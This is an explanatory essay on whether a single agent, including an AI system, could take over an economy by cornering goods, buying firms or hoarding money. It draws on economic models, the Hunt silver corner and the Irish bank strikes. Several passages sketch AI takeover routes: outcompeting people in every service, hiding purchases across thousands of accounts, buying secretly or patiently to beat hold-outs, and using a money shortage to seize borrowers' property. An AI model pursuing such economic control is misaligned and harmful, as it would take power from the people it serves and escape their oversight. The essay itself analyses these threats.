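# Can a single agent take over an economy by acquiring money, resources or market share?

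## What would it mean for one agent to take over an economy?

An economy is the system of work, trade and ownership through which people produce goods and services and decide who gets them. Economists call anyone or anything that makes choices in an economy an agent. Households, firms and governments are agents, and in writing on artificial intelligence, so is a software system that trades on its own account. People have long feared that a monopolist might grow until it controlled all the other agents. AI has revived this fear because a system that worked faster and more cheaply than people might become richer than any person or firm has ever been.

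One argument in the economics of AI is that no agent could take over an economy by buying things. In the simplest version, an agent with a great deal of money starts to buy up something other people need, such as grain. Each purchase leaves less grain for everyone else, so the price rises. Some owners, called hold-outs, refuse to sell because their grain will be worth more once everyone else has sold. Farmers plant more, and families eat potatoes instead. If the agent tries to collect all the money instead, people find something else to pay with, as Soviet citizens did when roubles bought little. The agent ends up with a lot of expensive grain but no control over the rest of the economy.

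This holds even if the agent is sensible and well funded, but only if other people are free to respond and have the means to do so. It leaves open what the agent was trying to achieve.

### Five meanings of taking over

Taking over an economy can mean holding most of its money or owning most of its assets, such as land, buildings, machines and company shares. It can also mean controlling the supply of something essential, directing production, or commanding people through law or force. People often confuse these five things without noticing, but even on a small island, a different person could have each one.

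Suppose a hundred families live on an island, where they farm, fish and pay each other in paper notes. A miser keeps nine tenths of the notes in a chest. She owns little besides a hut, and while the chest stays shut she affects her neighbours only by making notes scarce. A landlord owns nearly all the fields, houses and boats, but his grandfather leased them out for ninety-nine years at a low fixed rent, and the tenants plant and fish as they please. One woman owns the only spring, which is a small part of the island's property but lets her set the price of water. The tenants have hired a manager to run their cooperative. He decides what to plant in each field and how to share the harvest, but earns an ordinary wage. A magistrate with six constables can fine people, jail them or order them off their land, and she too earns a modest salary.

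Someone who holds one of these positions could soon gain another. The owner of the spring could charge for water until she owned the notes in the chest, if the magistrate allowed it. The magistrate could seize the spring in an afternoon, but the landlord can do very little until the leases run out. Using one position to gain another is a further step with its own obstacles, so a proof that an agent could gather most of the money would not show that it could run anything. People who depend on one spring would still be vulnerable to its owner even if someone proved that nobody can buy all the land.

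The kind of control over an economy that matters most here is the ability to decide what people produce and who receives it. On the island, the manager has that ability for as long as the tenants keep him on and the magistrate leaves him alone. Ownership often helps an agent gain this control, but less than one might expect from the sums involved. Norway's state investment fund is the world's largest single investor, with stakes in around 7,100 companies that come to about 1.5 per cent of all listed companies worldwide, according to Hindustan Times' *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026). The same article describes the fund's voting power as significant. With stakes that small, the fund can sway a shareholder vote, but it can't decide what a factory makes next month. The heirs of Walmart's founder own nearly 45 per cent of that one company, according to Nairametrics'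 *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). This gives them much more say over Walmart than the fund has over the companies it invests in. Even a full owner has to be able to manage what it owns, and there are limits to how large a firm can grow.

### Money, wealth and market power

Money is a claim that other people choose to honour. A baker accepts a banknote because she expects the miller to accept it from her. Even if one person held nine tenths of the banknotes, their worth would depend on what sellers would give for them. Taxes and debts that must be paid in a particular currency limit sellers' choice, because people need to obtain that currency to pay them. These obligations sustain demand for an official currency even when people would prefer another.

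Wealth is the market value of what someone owns, minus debts, on a given date. Income is what they receive over a period. If someone owns an orchard worth $100,000 that yields $5,000 of fruit a year, the $100,000 is wealth and the $5,000 is income. A buyer can spend wealth only once, whereas income renews itself, and much of the later argument depends on this difference.

Wealth is also an estimate. Bloomberg's index values stakes in public companies at their latest closing price, as IBTimes Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026) explains, and much of the wealth of the richest people is in shares they cannot simply cash out. The index put the wealth of Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, at $891 billion on 12 November 2026 and $813 billion on 25 November. By 3 December the figure was $902 billion, according to TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above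 combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). Swings of that size come mostly from changes in share prices. Exchange rates also affect measured wealth. In the third quarter of 2026, a stronger krone alone reduced the measured value of the Norwegian fund by about $50 billion, according to Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026).

Market power is the ability to move a price by buying, selling or withholding. One wheat farmer among ten thousand has none, because the price of bread does not change if he keeps his crop in the barn. The owner of the spring has a great deal because she has a corner in water, meaning she holds enough of it to set the price for those who must have it. How much such a position is worth depends on how strongly other people react to prices, which economists measure with elasticities.

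The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity that people buy when the price changes by one per cent. If the spring's owner raises her price by 10 per cent and families cut their use by only 2 per cent, the elasticity is −0.2 and her takings go up by nearly 8 per cent (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078). A fisherman who tries the same with mackerel may lose 30 per cent of his sales, an elasticity of −3, and his takings then fall by 23 per cent. For a seller who sets the price that earns the most, there is a standard formula:

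(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / |elasticity of demand|

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. A seller who faces an elasticity of −3 can keep a third of the price as margin, and one who faces −1.5 can keep two thirds. If the elasticity is below 1 in absolute value, the formula gives no profit-maximizing price. Raising the price keeps increasing profit until buyers start to dig wells or leave the island, which makes demand more elastic.

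The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the quantity producers offer when the price changes by one per cent. It depends heavily on how long they have to respond. If the price of bread doubles, farmers will supply hardly any extra wheat this week, but perhaps a lot more after the next harvest. The elasticity of supply of land in a given place stays near zero however long anyone waits.

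The elasticity of substitution measures how readily users replace one good or input with another when their relative price changes. If bread becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to potatoes, and people respond by eating 20 per cent more potatoes for each loaf, the elasticity is 2, and spending on bread falls by about 8 per cent relative to spending on potatoes. If they ate only 5 per cent more potatoes for each loaf, the elasticity would be 0.5, and spending on bread would rise relative to spending on potatoes. Making a good scarcer therefore reduces the share of spending that goes to its owner when the elasticity is above 1, and increases it when the elasticity is below 1.

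### How large the largest owners are

World output is the value that all producers add in a year, plus taxes on products, minus subsidies. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), from April, projects $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, up from $118.2 trillion for 2025. The World Bank's figure for 2025, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)* (2026), is almost the same at $118.4 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, the IMF projection for 2026 is $222.8 trillion. The market-rate total is the better one to compare with an agent's money, because a buyer with dollars pays market rates.

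Musk had the largest private fortune, at $902 billion, which was $43 billion more than the next three combined. It had earlier passed $1 trillion for a time in June 2026 and again in October. The ten richest people had a combined $2.8 trillion on 1 December, according to Forbes figures reported by Nairametrics. Norway's sovereign wealth fund held about $2.35 trillion at the end of September. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted more than 3,000 billionaires, with a total of $19.7 trillion.

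A fortune should be compared with world wealth, and figures for the Norwegian fund let us estimate the largest share of it that each holding could be. Habertürk reports that 72.1 per cent of the fund, or about $1.7 trillion, is in stocks. If that is 1.5 per cent of the value of all listed companies, those companies are worth roughly $113 trillion. World wealth must be larger, since it also includes houses, land and private businesses. The last column of the table divides each holding by $113 trillion, so the true shares of world wealth are smaller, probably by a wide margin.

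| Owner | Value | Share of 2026 world output | Equivalent in days of world output | Share of world wealth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $902bn | 0.7% | 2.6 | 0.8% |
| Norway's sovereign fund | $2.35tn | 1.9% | 6.8 | 2.1% |
| The ten richest people | $2.8tn | 2.2% | 8.1 | 2.5% |
| All billionaires | $19.7tn | 15.6% | 57 | 17% |

If the richest person alive could sell every share he owns at the quoted price, he could buy less than three days of the world's output. All the billionaires together could buy about eight weeks of it.

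Personal wealth is also spread over many households. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers 56 markets that the bank estimates hold over 92 per cent of the world's wealth. The United States has 37.5 per cent of the total and Greater China 18.5 per cent, according to a summary of the report in Al Jazeera's *مليون مليونير جديد في عام.. كيف تتغير خريطة الثروة العالمية؟* (2026). To own half of the world's personal wealth, an agent would need everything that American households own and about two thirds of what households in Greater China own. This calculation uses today's prices, which would change if an agent tried to acquire that much.

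So no existing owner is close to being rich enough to start buying up the world economy. This is weaker evidence against a takeover than it looks, because the size of current fortunes tells us little about how fast a new one could grow. Musk's fortune nearly doubled from $461.7 billion in the year to December 2026, according to Bloomberg figures reported by TASS.

### Two routes

An agent could try to take over an economy by spending money it already has. It could also try to do so by selling many services, each better or cheaper than anyone else's, and accumulating the income.

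Today's largest fortunes came mostly from selling goods and services. Of the ten people on the Bloomberg list that IBTimes Australia reproduces, eight owe their wealth mainly to shares in companies they founded or ran. The other two are Warren Buffett, who made his fortune by investing, and Jim Walton, the son of Walmart's founder. None of the eight had to buy out an industry first. Their companies attracted customers, and investors then paid high prices for the shares because they expected profits to follow. But each of the eight did this in only one or a few lines of business, and it is uncertain how far the pattern would apply to an agent that was ahead in nearly every line of business.

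A newcomer arrives on the island with no money. She mends nets, sets bones, keeps accounts and teaches children, doing each job better than the islander who did it before and at half the price. She doesn't need anyone to sell her anything, so nobody can stop her by refusing to sell. The prices of the services she offers fall. The net-mender can keep his workshop, but his customers have already left. An AI system that outdid people at accounting, law, medicine and engineering would be in her position, except that copies of it could work in many places at once.

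Substitution now helps the newcomer rather than the islanders. A high elasticity of substitution protects them from someone who has cornered the grain, because they can switch to potatoes. But when the newcomer offers to mend nets, it lets customers switch to her, and the more easily her work replaces the islanders' work, the faster she takes the market. Because she is the alternative they switch to, the argument that people always find alternatives is a fair answer to worries about the grain buyer but a poor one to worries about her.

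She does not necessarily end up in control. Because she charges half the old price, much of the benefit goes to her customers. A second newcomer with the same skills could undercut her until her profit margin was gone. If she never spends her earnings, the islanders have had years of good work in exchange for paper. If she spends them on fields and boats, she faces the same rising prices and owners who hold out as any other buyer, though she has new income to spend every week.

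## What happens when one buyer tries to buy up everything?

A buyer who wants most of a good has to outbid the people who already use it and keep buying as long as producers make more. The cost depends on how strongly producers and other users respond to the price.

Suppose an agent decides to take a share f of the wheat harvest every year. Before it arrives, farmers grow one unit of wheat and sell it at a price of 1, so the whole harvest brings in 1. At a price of p, farmers grow p^ε, where ε is the elasticity of supply, and other users buy p^(−η), where η is the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Other users can only buy what the agent leaves them:

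(1 − f) × p^ε = p^(−η)

Solving this for the price gives:

p = (1 − f)^(−1/(ε + η))

The agent pays that price for its share of a harvest that has grown to p^ε. Its outlay is f × p × p^ε, or:

outlay per year = f × (1 − f)^(−(1 + ε)/(ε + η))

If both elasticities are 1, buying a fraction f of the harvest costs f/(1 − f) times what the whole harvest used to sell for. Half of the harvest costs as much as the whole used to, 90 per cent costs 9 times as much, and 99 per cent costs 99 times as much. This is because, with a demand elasticity of 1, other users spend the same total whatever the price. If that total buys them a tenth of the harvest, the agent's nine tenths must cost nine times that total.

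If the agent buys 90 per cent of the wheat, the price rises to about 3.2 times its old level, and farmers grow about 3.2 times as much. The remaining tenth equals 32 per cent of the old harvest, so other people still get about a third of the wheat they used to eat. The agent has nearly three old harvests in its barns and will have to pay the same amount again next year to buy the same share.

Few buyers could pay such a bill even once. If people spend 1 per cent of world output on a good, or about $1.26 trillion a year, buying half of it would use up Elon Musk's fortune in less than nine months. Buying 90 per cent would cost $11.4 trillion a year, four times the combined fortunes of the ten richest people.

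### Why cheap goods to corner give little power

The amount the buyer spends depends heavily on the elasticity of demand. The table keeps the elasticity of supply at 1 and gives each outlay as a multiple of what the whole harvest used to sell for.

| Elasticity of other users' demand | Outlay for 50% | Outlay for 90% | Outlay for 99% | Price when the agent takes 90% | What others still get at 90% |
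|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (close substitutes) | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 0.25 (few substitutes) | 1.5 | 36 | 1,570 | 6.3 | 63% |

If people are nearly as happy with potatoes as with wheat, the agent can buy 90 per cent of the wheat for only 2.3 times the value of the old harvest. But it gains very little bargaining power, because nobody would obey its orders to get wheat back when they can eat potatoes instead.

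If people have few substitutes for wheat, they would give up a lot to get it, so they also bid hard against an agent that is trying to buy it all. Corners that would bring more power therefore tend to cost more. The exception is an agent that already owns the only source of something essential, because it can withhold the good without buying it first.

The formula assumes that both elasticities stay the same however far the price moves, which becomes unrealistic for very large shares. In the bottom row, where the agent takes 99 per cent, other people would spend nearly 16 times as much on wheat as before. Many families don't have that much money, so they would drop out of the bidding, and the last few per cent would cost the agent less than the table shows. In the short run, though, farmers can't grow 3.2 times as much wheat, so the agent would pay a higher price and other people would get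 less.

Buying everything at once would be harder than buying one good. People can't switch from wheat to potatoes if the agent is buying the potatoes too, and farmers can't hire more workers if every other industry is also trying to expand. Supply and demand both become less elastic, so prices rise faster. The people who sold to the agent also have its money, which they can use to bid for whatever is left.

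### Buying the producers instead

An agent could avoid paying for each harvest by buying the farms. It would then have to deal with the hold-outs.

Suppose three people each own a mineral spring. Bottling the water costs nothing, and the price is 1 − Q when the owners sell a total quantity Q. A single owner of all three springs would sell 1/2 a unit at a price of 1/2 and earn 1/4. If n owners compete, each choosing how much to sell given what the others are selling, each earns 1/(n + 1)², so three owners earn 1/16 each and two earn 1/9 each.

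An outsider now tries to buy all three springs. If the other two owners sell and one refuses, she will have a single rival and earn 1/9, so no owner will sell for less than that. Three springs at 1/9 each cost 1/3, but the monopoly earns only 1/4. At 1/12 each, the buyer would break even and every owner would get more than the 1/16 she earns now, but each owner would rather refuse while the other two accept.

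If there were only two springs, the outsider could buy both for 2/9 and make a small profit. With ten, it would have to pay 10/9, more than four times what the monopoly earns. A buyer who already owned one of three springs wouldn't gain from buying the other two either, because after paying their owners it would have only 1/36 left, less than the 1/16 it already earns.

*The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) analysed two formal games in which firms can buy their rivals. It found that buying out competitors could produce a monopoly only in industries with relatively few firms. Partial monopolies were either limited in scope or could be prevented by barring any owner from acquiring more than half of the firms.

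*Mergers for Monopoly* (Mackay, 1984), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, reports a similar result. In Mackay's model, the firms that merge have to cut their output to keep the price up. An owner who stays outside gets the same high price and can sell as much as he likes, so he earns more than the typical merged firm. A promoter who starts with no firms and has to pay every owner what that owner would earn by staying outside always loses money.

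The promoter could try to solve this by making each offer conditional on every owner accepting. No owner could then stay out and benefit from the high price. But each owner would have a veto, and could ask for extra money for not using it.

US Steel doesn't fit this theory well, because hold-outs can make a monopoly expensive without preventing it. In 1901 its organisers paid much more for the companies they combined than those companies seemed to be worth. Mackay quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who thought that the price reflected the monopoly profits the organisers expected, and that US Steel's shareholders did as well over the years as those of other large firms.

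Mackay assumed that no new firms could enter the industry. Pesendorfer (2005), in *Mergers under entry*, studied an industry where one new firm enters every period. Suppose two firms merge, facing the same demand as the springs. In the first period they earn 1/4, compared with a combined 2/9 if they had stayed separate. In the next period a new firm enters and the merged firm earns 1/9, while two separate firms would have earned 1/16 each, or 1/8 together. If nobody merges again, the merged firm's profits over all periods total 0.645, compared with 0.79 for the two separate firms. Firms that care enough about the future would turn down even a merger that gave them a monopoly.

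New firms appear automatically in this model, but in a real industry, a buyer offering high prices would give people a reason to start them. If an agent pays $10 million for any bakery and a bakery costs $2 million to build, people will build bakeries to sell to the agent. Raising the offer only encourages more building. The agent can stop this by lowering its offer, but then some existing bakers will refuse to sell.

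A rich firm may still be able to buy newcomers for a long time. Pesendorfer found that a merger becomes more profitable if it leads to further mergers, and that this can happen even in an industry with many firms. Microsoft bought at least 24 companies between 1988 and 1998, and the toymakers Hasbro and Mattel often bought new rivals soon after they appeared. These companies could pay for acquisitions from the profits of a successful business. An agent trying to do the same in every industry would need enough income to pay for all the acquisitions.

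### The Hunt brothers' silver

The best-known attempt to buy up a commodity is the Hunt family's purchase of silver in 1979 and 1980. The main official account of how it ended is *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Bunker and Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oilman, began buying in the early 1970s, when silver cost about $2 an ounce, which they thought was too cheap. They eventually had about 50 million ounces, and the price passed $6. Then Mexico sold 55 million ounces and the price fell back.

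The brothers bought silver on a larger scale in the summer of 1979, partly through a Bermuda company that the family shared with two Saudi investors. They and this company had about 123 million ounces at the end of July and 195 million at the end of the year. This was about 15 per cent of estimated world stocks and more than American industry used in a year. The price rose from less than $10 an ounce at the start of August to $34.45 at the end of December, and passed $50 on 17 January 1980.

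About half of the Hunts' position was in futures contracts, agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Futures make corners easier because many sellers don't own the metal. A seller who can't find silver by the delivery date has to pay the contract holder to release him. In mid-December, contracts to buy silver between February and May covered 3.4 times as much silver as was freely available, according to Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*.

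Futures also let the Hunts control a lot of silver with little money. At the end of December, a deposit of $30,000 was enough for a contract on more than $170,000 worth of silver. Brokers paid the Hunts about $97 million in cash for each dollar that the price per ounce rose. By the end of the year, the brothers had received about $1.4 billion. If the price fell, they would have to pay brokers at the same rate.

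As the price rose, industrial users quickly cut their purchases and owners of silver brought it to market. Professional dealers were also glad to sell. In January the metals trader Phibro agreed to sell the Hunts 28.5 million ounces for about $1.04 billion, or about $36 an ounce, when the market price was between $38.75 and $48.70. Phibro had sold futures to protect itself against a fall in the price of its stock, and was struggling to make the payments those contracts required as silver rose.

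The two main American silver exchanges, Comex and the Chicago Board of Trade, raised the deposits that traders had to make and limited the number of contracts they could hold. On 21 January Comex allowed traders only to close existing positions. The Chicago exchange imposed a similar rule for some contracts the next morning, and that day the price of silver fell by about $10 to $34. The Hunts accused the exchanges' governors of acting out of self-interest, since several governors or their employers stood to lose if silver kept rising. The futures regulator, the CFTC, found no evidence proving a conflict of interest.

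The Hunts now had to borrow to keep their silver. Their loans rose from $522 million in mid-January to $1.4 billion in late March, and more and more lenders refused them. Barclays turned down a $100 million loan partly because the Hunts would have had to pledge so much silver that selling it after a default would have pushed down the price and left the bank with too little to cover the debt.

Between 10 and 27 March, silver fell from $29.75 to $10.80 an ounce. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that a leading brokerage had warned him on 26 March that the Hunts were failing to make large payments (Volcker, 1980). The Hunts' silver had an apparent value of more than $9.8 billion when the price was $50, but 195 million ounces would have been worth about $2.1 billion at $10.80.

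Even some of the low quoted prices were higher than anyone would pay. Exchange rules limited how far most futures could fall in a day, so by 27 March the average quoted price of these contracts was more than $13 above the price of silver for immediate delivery. Brokers had to sell the Hunts' contracts for much less than the quoted price.

The Hunts avoided bankruptcy in 1980 by pledging their other property. Thirteen banks lent $1.1 billion to the family's oil company so it could pay the brothers' silver debts. Phibro's parent company kept 8.5 million ounces of silver that the Hunts had put up as security and took a share of their Arctic oil licences.

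Bunker and Herbert Hunt lost more than $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. In 1988 a New York jury found that the brothers had conspired to corner silver and ordered them and two other parties to pay more than $130 million to Peru's state silver company (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

### How much of the price was their doing?

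Some economists doubt that the Hunts were responsible for the price of silver. *Revisiting the Silver Crisis* (Bredin, Potì and Salvador, 2023) models three kinds of trader: long-term investors, speculators who rationally forecast the next price change, and manipulators who expect the opposite of the rational forecast. In this model, speculators had the most influence on silver in the late 1970s, and manipulators had little at any time.

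This is an unusual way to describe a manipulator. The model also uses prices rather than records of who bought the silver, so it might classify a huge purchase by the Hunts as speculation. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) explains that economists and courts have long argued about what manipulation is and how to prove it.

The cost formula gives another reason to doubt that the Hunts acted alone. If their 15 per cent of world stocks had caused the entire fivefold rise, the two elasticities would have to add up to about 0.1, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in the price would change supply and demand by a total of about 1 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the formula describes a yearly harvest and silver is a stock of metal that people keep for years. But so small a response is hard to reconcile with the SEC's account of users cutting back quickly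 and owners rushing to sell. Other people were probably buying too, in the hope that the price would keep rising.

If Bredin and colleagues are right, the Hunts, one of the richest families in America, had less effect on the price than most people think. If the jury was right, they did raise the price but couldn't keep it high or sell out at the top. Either way, the case suggests that buying commodities is an unpromising way to take over an economy.

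Some corners last much longer. Yasuo Hamanaka, a copper trader at the Japanese trading house Sumitomo, hid unauthorised deals from his employer for about ten years. By November 1995 he controlled 93 per cent of the claims to copper in the London Metal Exchange's warehouses, and traders who had promised to deliver copper they didn't have had to pay his price. *Cornered* (Pirrong, 2007) describes copper in the mid-1990s as "massively manipulated", and also lists soybeans in 1989 and crude oil in the 1990s among the markets that traders manipulated.

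Hamanaka's high prices drew copper from the New York exchange's warehouses into the London exchange's. American regulators became suspicious when London stocks grew despite prices typical of a shortage. After Sumitomo discovered the scheme, it began to sell his holdings, and copper fell from $2,800 a tonne in May 1996 to $1,800 in late June. The company lost $2.6 billion. For a while Hamanaka had power over traders with delivery deadlines, but most of the world's copper was outside the exchange warehouses.

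### Buyers who accept losses, hide or wait

The Hunts wanted to make money, and so do the buyers in most economic models of takeovers. But an agent that wanted control might be willing to lose money to get it.

Such an agent can pay 1/3 for the three springs, which are worth 1/4 to it as a monopoly, and accept the loss. It can also leave a stubborn owner alone. If it buys nine springs out of ten, the price of water rises from 1/11 to 1/3, more than halfway to the monopoly price of 1/2. The hold-out problem is therefore weaker against a buyer who values control for its own sake, at least in one small industry.

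But owners who discover that the buyer will accept any loss have a strong reason to ask for a higher price. An agent buying a yearly harvest also has to accept the same loss every year. If both elasticities are 1, buying 90 per cent of the wheat each year for ten years costs 90 times what one year's harvest used to sell for.

An agent with enough cash would also avoid what ruined the Hunts, who had bought silver with borrowed money. With no lenders to repay, it could keep its silver while the price fell. It would then own a lot of silver, but industry would already have learned to use less of it.

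Secrecy helps more against hold-outs than against rising prices. In Mackay's model, a promoter who secretly buys enough firms may then find it profitable to buy more in the open. The early sellers accept an ordinary price because they don't expect a monopoly. The promoter may lose money on the later purchases, but the firms it already owns can gain more in value than it loses.

Buying a lot of a commodity raises its price, whether or not other people know who the buyer is. A trader quoted in Financial Advisor's *Hunt's Death Revives Memory of Billions Lost on Silver Wager* said the Hunts bought so much silver in the late 1970s that they needed other people to buy it for them. Silver rose fivefold, even though the SEC found no public disclosure of the size of their holdings before 27 March 1980 and each broker knew little about the Hunts' dealings with other brokers.

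The Cato Institute's *Modern Energy Market Manipulation*, a review of a book by the economist Andrew Kleit, explains his point that a trader who plans to corner an energy market by withholding supplies must first buy up futures without driving up their price. By spreading its orders over thousands of accounts, an AI system could hide its identity better than the Hunts did. But its purchases would still use up the available supply, and sellers may stop dealing with anyone who seems to know more than they do.

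Buying slowly gives producers time to expand, which makes the good cheaper but weakens the corner. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 0.25 and the agent buys 90 per cent of the harvest. If the elasticity of supply is 1, this costs 36 times what the harvest used to sell for and leaves other people with 63 per cent of their old quantity. If farmers have time to clear more land and the elasticity of supply rises to 3, the cost falls to about 15 times, but other people get 84 per cent of their old quantity and hardly need to deal with the agent.

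Patience is more useful for buying things that people can't make more of, such as land. By Mackay's reasoning, a promoter could profitably buy a whole industry if it bought firms one at a time and paid each owner only what keeping the firm was worth at that moment. But owners who see what is happening wait for a later round, when the price will be higher. So the method works only if the promoter can keep its plan secret or commit to stop buying.

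A buyer of farmland might manage this for a long time by buying only fields that come up for sale anyway. If 2 per cent of other people's land comes up for sale each year, and the buyer takes half of what is for sale and never sells, it will own half of all the land after about 69 years. It would need a large income throughout, and the families who still owned land near the end would have to remain unaware of why the same buyer kept buying.

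## What do people do when money is hoarded or stops buying goods?

An agent that can't afford to buy up the goods might try to collect the money instead, as the miser on the island has done. Suppose the hundred families used to pay each other with 1,000 notes, and she now keeps 900 of them in her chest.

In *Of the Balance of Trade* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined almost the same case, in which four fifths of the money in Great Britain vanished overnight. He argued that wages and prices would fall in proportion, so people could buy as much as before with the coins they had left. In *Of Money*, he explained that hoarding coins affects prices in the same way as destroying them, because hoarded coins aren't spent on goods.

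Economists now express this reasoning with an equation:

M × V = P × Y

M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average note buys something), P is the average price and Y is the quantity of goods sold. Both sides equal total spending, so the equation is true by definition. Before the miser started hoarding, each of the 1,000 notes changed hands five times a year, and together they bought 5,000 baskets of goods at 1 note each. With 100 notes left in circulation, changing hands just as often, families spend 500 notes a year. If they still sell 5,000 baskets, the price must fall to a tenth of a note.

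The equation doesn't determine which of the four quantities will change. Families might pass the notes on faster. If each note changed hands ten times a year, the price would fall only to a fifth of a note. If sellers are slow to cut their prices, families will buy fewer baskets. AdamSmithWorks' *The Continuing Relevance of David Hume's Musings on Money* says that economists now consider velocity as important for stable prices as the quantity of money, and that a sudden wish to hoard can make prices swing wildly.

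Once prices have fallen, the miser has little influence over anyone. She has made each of the other 100 notes worth ten times as much, and the families who hold them decide what to plant and whom to pay.

### What a hoard costs and what it can buy

The miser had to give something for her notes. Suppose she sold baskets of goods, or services worth as much, and did so slowly enough for prices to adjust. Her first notes cost her one basket each. When only 200 notes were left in circulation, a basket sold for a fifth of a note, so she had to give five baskets for each note. If velocity and output stay the same, collecting a share f of the notes costs:

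cost in baskets = (Y / V) × ln(1 / (1 − f))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Y/V is 1,000 baskets, the amount all the notes together could buy at the start. Collecting 90 per cent of the notes costs about 2,300 baskets, a little less than half a year's output. Collecting 99 per cent costs about 4,600.

So money is cheaper to corner than wheat. Raising the share of wheat cornered from 90 to 99 per cent multiplied the yearly bill by eleven when both elasticities were 1. Families need a certain amount of bread, but they can manage with fewer notes when prices are low because each note buys more. This makes hoarding money cheap, but also a poor way to put pressure on anyone.

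At the new prices, the miser's 900 notes are worth 9,000 baskets, nearly two years of the island's output. She can't buy that many, because every note she spends goes back into circulation and pushes prices up again. If she spends them slowly, she gets back the 2,300 baskets she gave for them. If she spends them evenly over one year, and families pass each note on five times a year as before, she gets about 1,440 baskets, or 29 per cent of that year's output.

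That could still do damage. In one year she could hire many people or buy many boats, and she might keep the boats. But she would then be an ordinary buyer with a large budget, facing rising prices and sellers who hold out.

Hume saw no natural limit to hoarding. He thought that a small city like Geneva could collect nine tenths of Europe's money if it kept hoarding for ages. He expected human nature to prevent this, because stronger neighbours would rob a weak state with a huge treasure, and a great state would waste the money on dangerous projects. Athens and its allies stored more than 10,000 talents over about fifty years and then spent them on ruinous ventures. Some fifty years later, by Hume's reckoning, everything in the republic, including the land and houses, was worth less than 6,000 talents.

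Hume also believed that Henry VII of England had gathered perhaps three quarters of the country's money within twenty years, and that his subjects hardly noticed. Hume took these sums from earlier historians, so they are better as illustrations than as measurements. An AI system might be able to hoard money for longer than a king and be harder to rob, but it would still have to spend the money to get anything.

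### Printing more, and the danger of debt

In Hume's time money was mostly gold and silver. A country that lost its coins would have lower prices, sell more abroad and earn the coins back from its neighbours. This wouldn't help if the hoarder was collecting coins in every country at once.

Modern central banks can remedy this more quickly by creating new money, which costs them almost nothing. If the islanders' cooperative prints 900 notes and pays them out as wages, prices return to their old level and the miser's hoard loses nine tenths of its apparent value. She might then spend the hoard, which would put 1,900 notes in circulation and nearly double prices unless the cooperative took some back through taxes or borrowing. The cooperative could also issue notes of a new design and refuse to exchange old ones for anyone who couldn't explain where they came from.

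The issuer has to act quickly because a shortage of money does the most harm before prices adjust. Hume described employers who hire fewer workers while food costs the same, and farmers who can't sell their corn but still owe the same rent.

Debts make this worse. A fisherman who borrowed 10 notes when a basket cost 1 note owed the equivalent of 10 baskets. If the price falls to a tenth of a note, he owes the equivalent of 100 baskets. If he borrowed from the miser and pledged his boat, she will probably end up with it. Like the traders who had promised the Hunts silver they didn't have, he owes something that has become harder to get.

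A hoarder who is also a lender can use a shortage of money to take property from borrowers who cannot repay, which is a more serious threat than hoarding alone. This works only if many people owe fixed sums, the courts insist on payment in notes, and the issuer does not print more.

### Ireland without its banks

People don't always have to wait for the issuer to act. Hume mentioned parts of Europe where coins were so scarce that landlords took their rent in produce. In Ireland in 1970, people used each other's promises to pay as money.

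A dispute with staff closed most of Ireland's banks in May 1970, and they didn't reopen until mid-November. Norman and Zimmerman (2016), in *The cheque republic*, used the Bank of England's archive to find out how people managed. Notes ran short in some places because no bank was moving them to where people needed them, and the central bank had no practical way to put more into circulation. So people went on writing cheques that nobody could cash at a bank. About ten million cheques, worth more than £3 billion, changed hands during the dispute.

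A cheque of this kind was an IOU, and whoever accepted it had to judge whether the writer could pay. Pub owners were good at this because they knew their customers. One publican near Dublin was holding thousands of pounds in cheques from his regulars but refused cheques from strangers. He supposed he had kept a few local factories going. Shops also cashed cheques, so the cash they took in went back into circulation as wages.

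*Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) reports figures by the economist Antoin Murphy on three Irish bank strikes, in 1966, 1970 and 1976. In each strike, notes, coins and usable bank deposits fell by more than 80 per cent, about as large a loss as the one Hume imagined. During the 1966 strike, the value of retail sales fell by only 0.2 per cent in May and 1.3 per cent in June, and recovered in July, so prices can't have fallen by anything like four fifths. People had replaced most of the missing money with credit before sellers needed to cut their prices.

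The bank closures caused problems for businesses. A builder told a reporter in 1970 that he employed 10 people and would have been hiring 30 if the banks had been open. He spent Wednesday to Friday each week scraping together cash for wages. In a central bank survey, 60 per cent of firms said they had moved staff from other work to deal with payments.

Horgan and colleagues found that Irish output grew by only 0.8 per cent in 1966, when a strike shut the banks for three months, after growing by an average of 4 per cent a year from 1961 to 1965. Electricity production fell by 8.6 per cent in the first month of the strike. The bank strike accounted for less than half of the working days that Ireland lost to strikes in 1966, so some of the slowdown probably had other causes.

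Historians disagree even about what Murphy found. Norman and Zimmerman write that he saw no evidence of harm to retail sales in 1970, while Horgan and colleagues write that sales fell well below what he would have expected without the strikes. In either case, retail sales figures would leave out much of the damage to builders, exporters and importers.

Irish people were still using their own currency during the bank strike, since their cheques were promises to pay Irish pounds. They accepted the cheques because they expected the banks to reopen. When banks are open, debts can cancel out. If a grocer owes a baker, the baker owes a miller and the miller owes the grocer, nobody needs to hand over cash. With the banks shut, the unpaid cheques piled up. *Money and Credit* (2018) argues that private credit could relieve the shortage of money only up to a point, and that the economy would have suffered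 much more if the strike had gone on and people had started to protect themselves from the growing risk.

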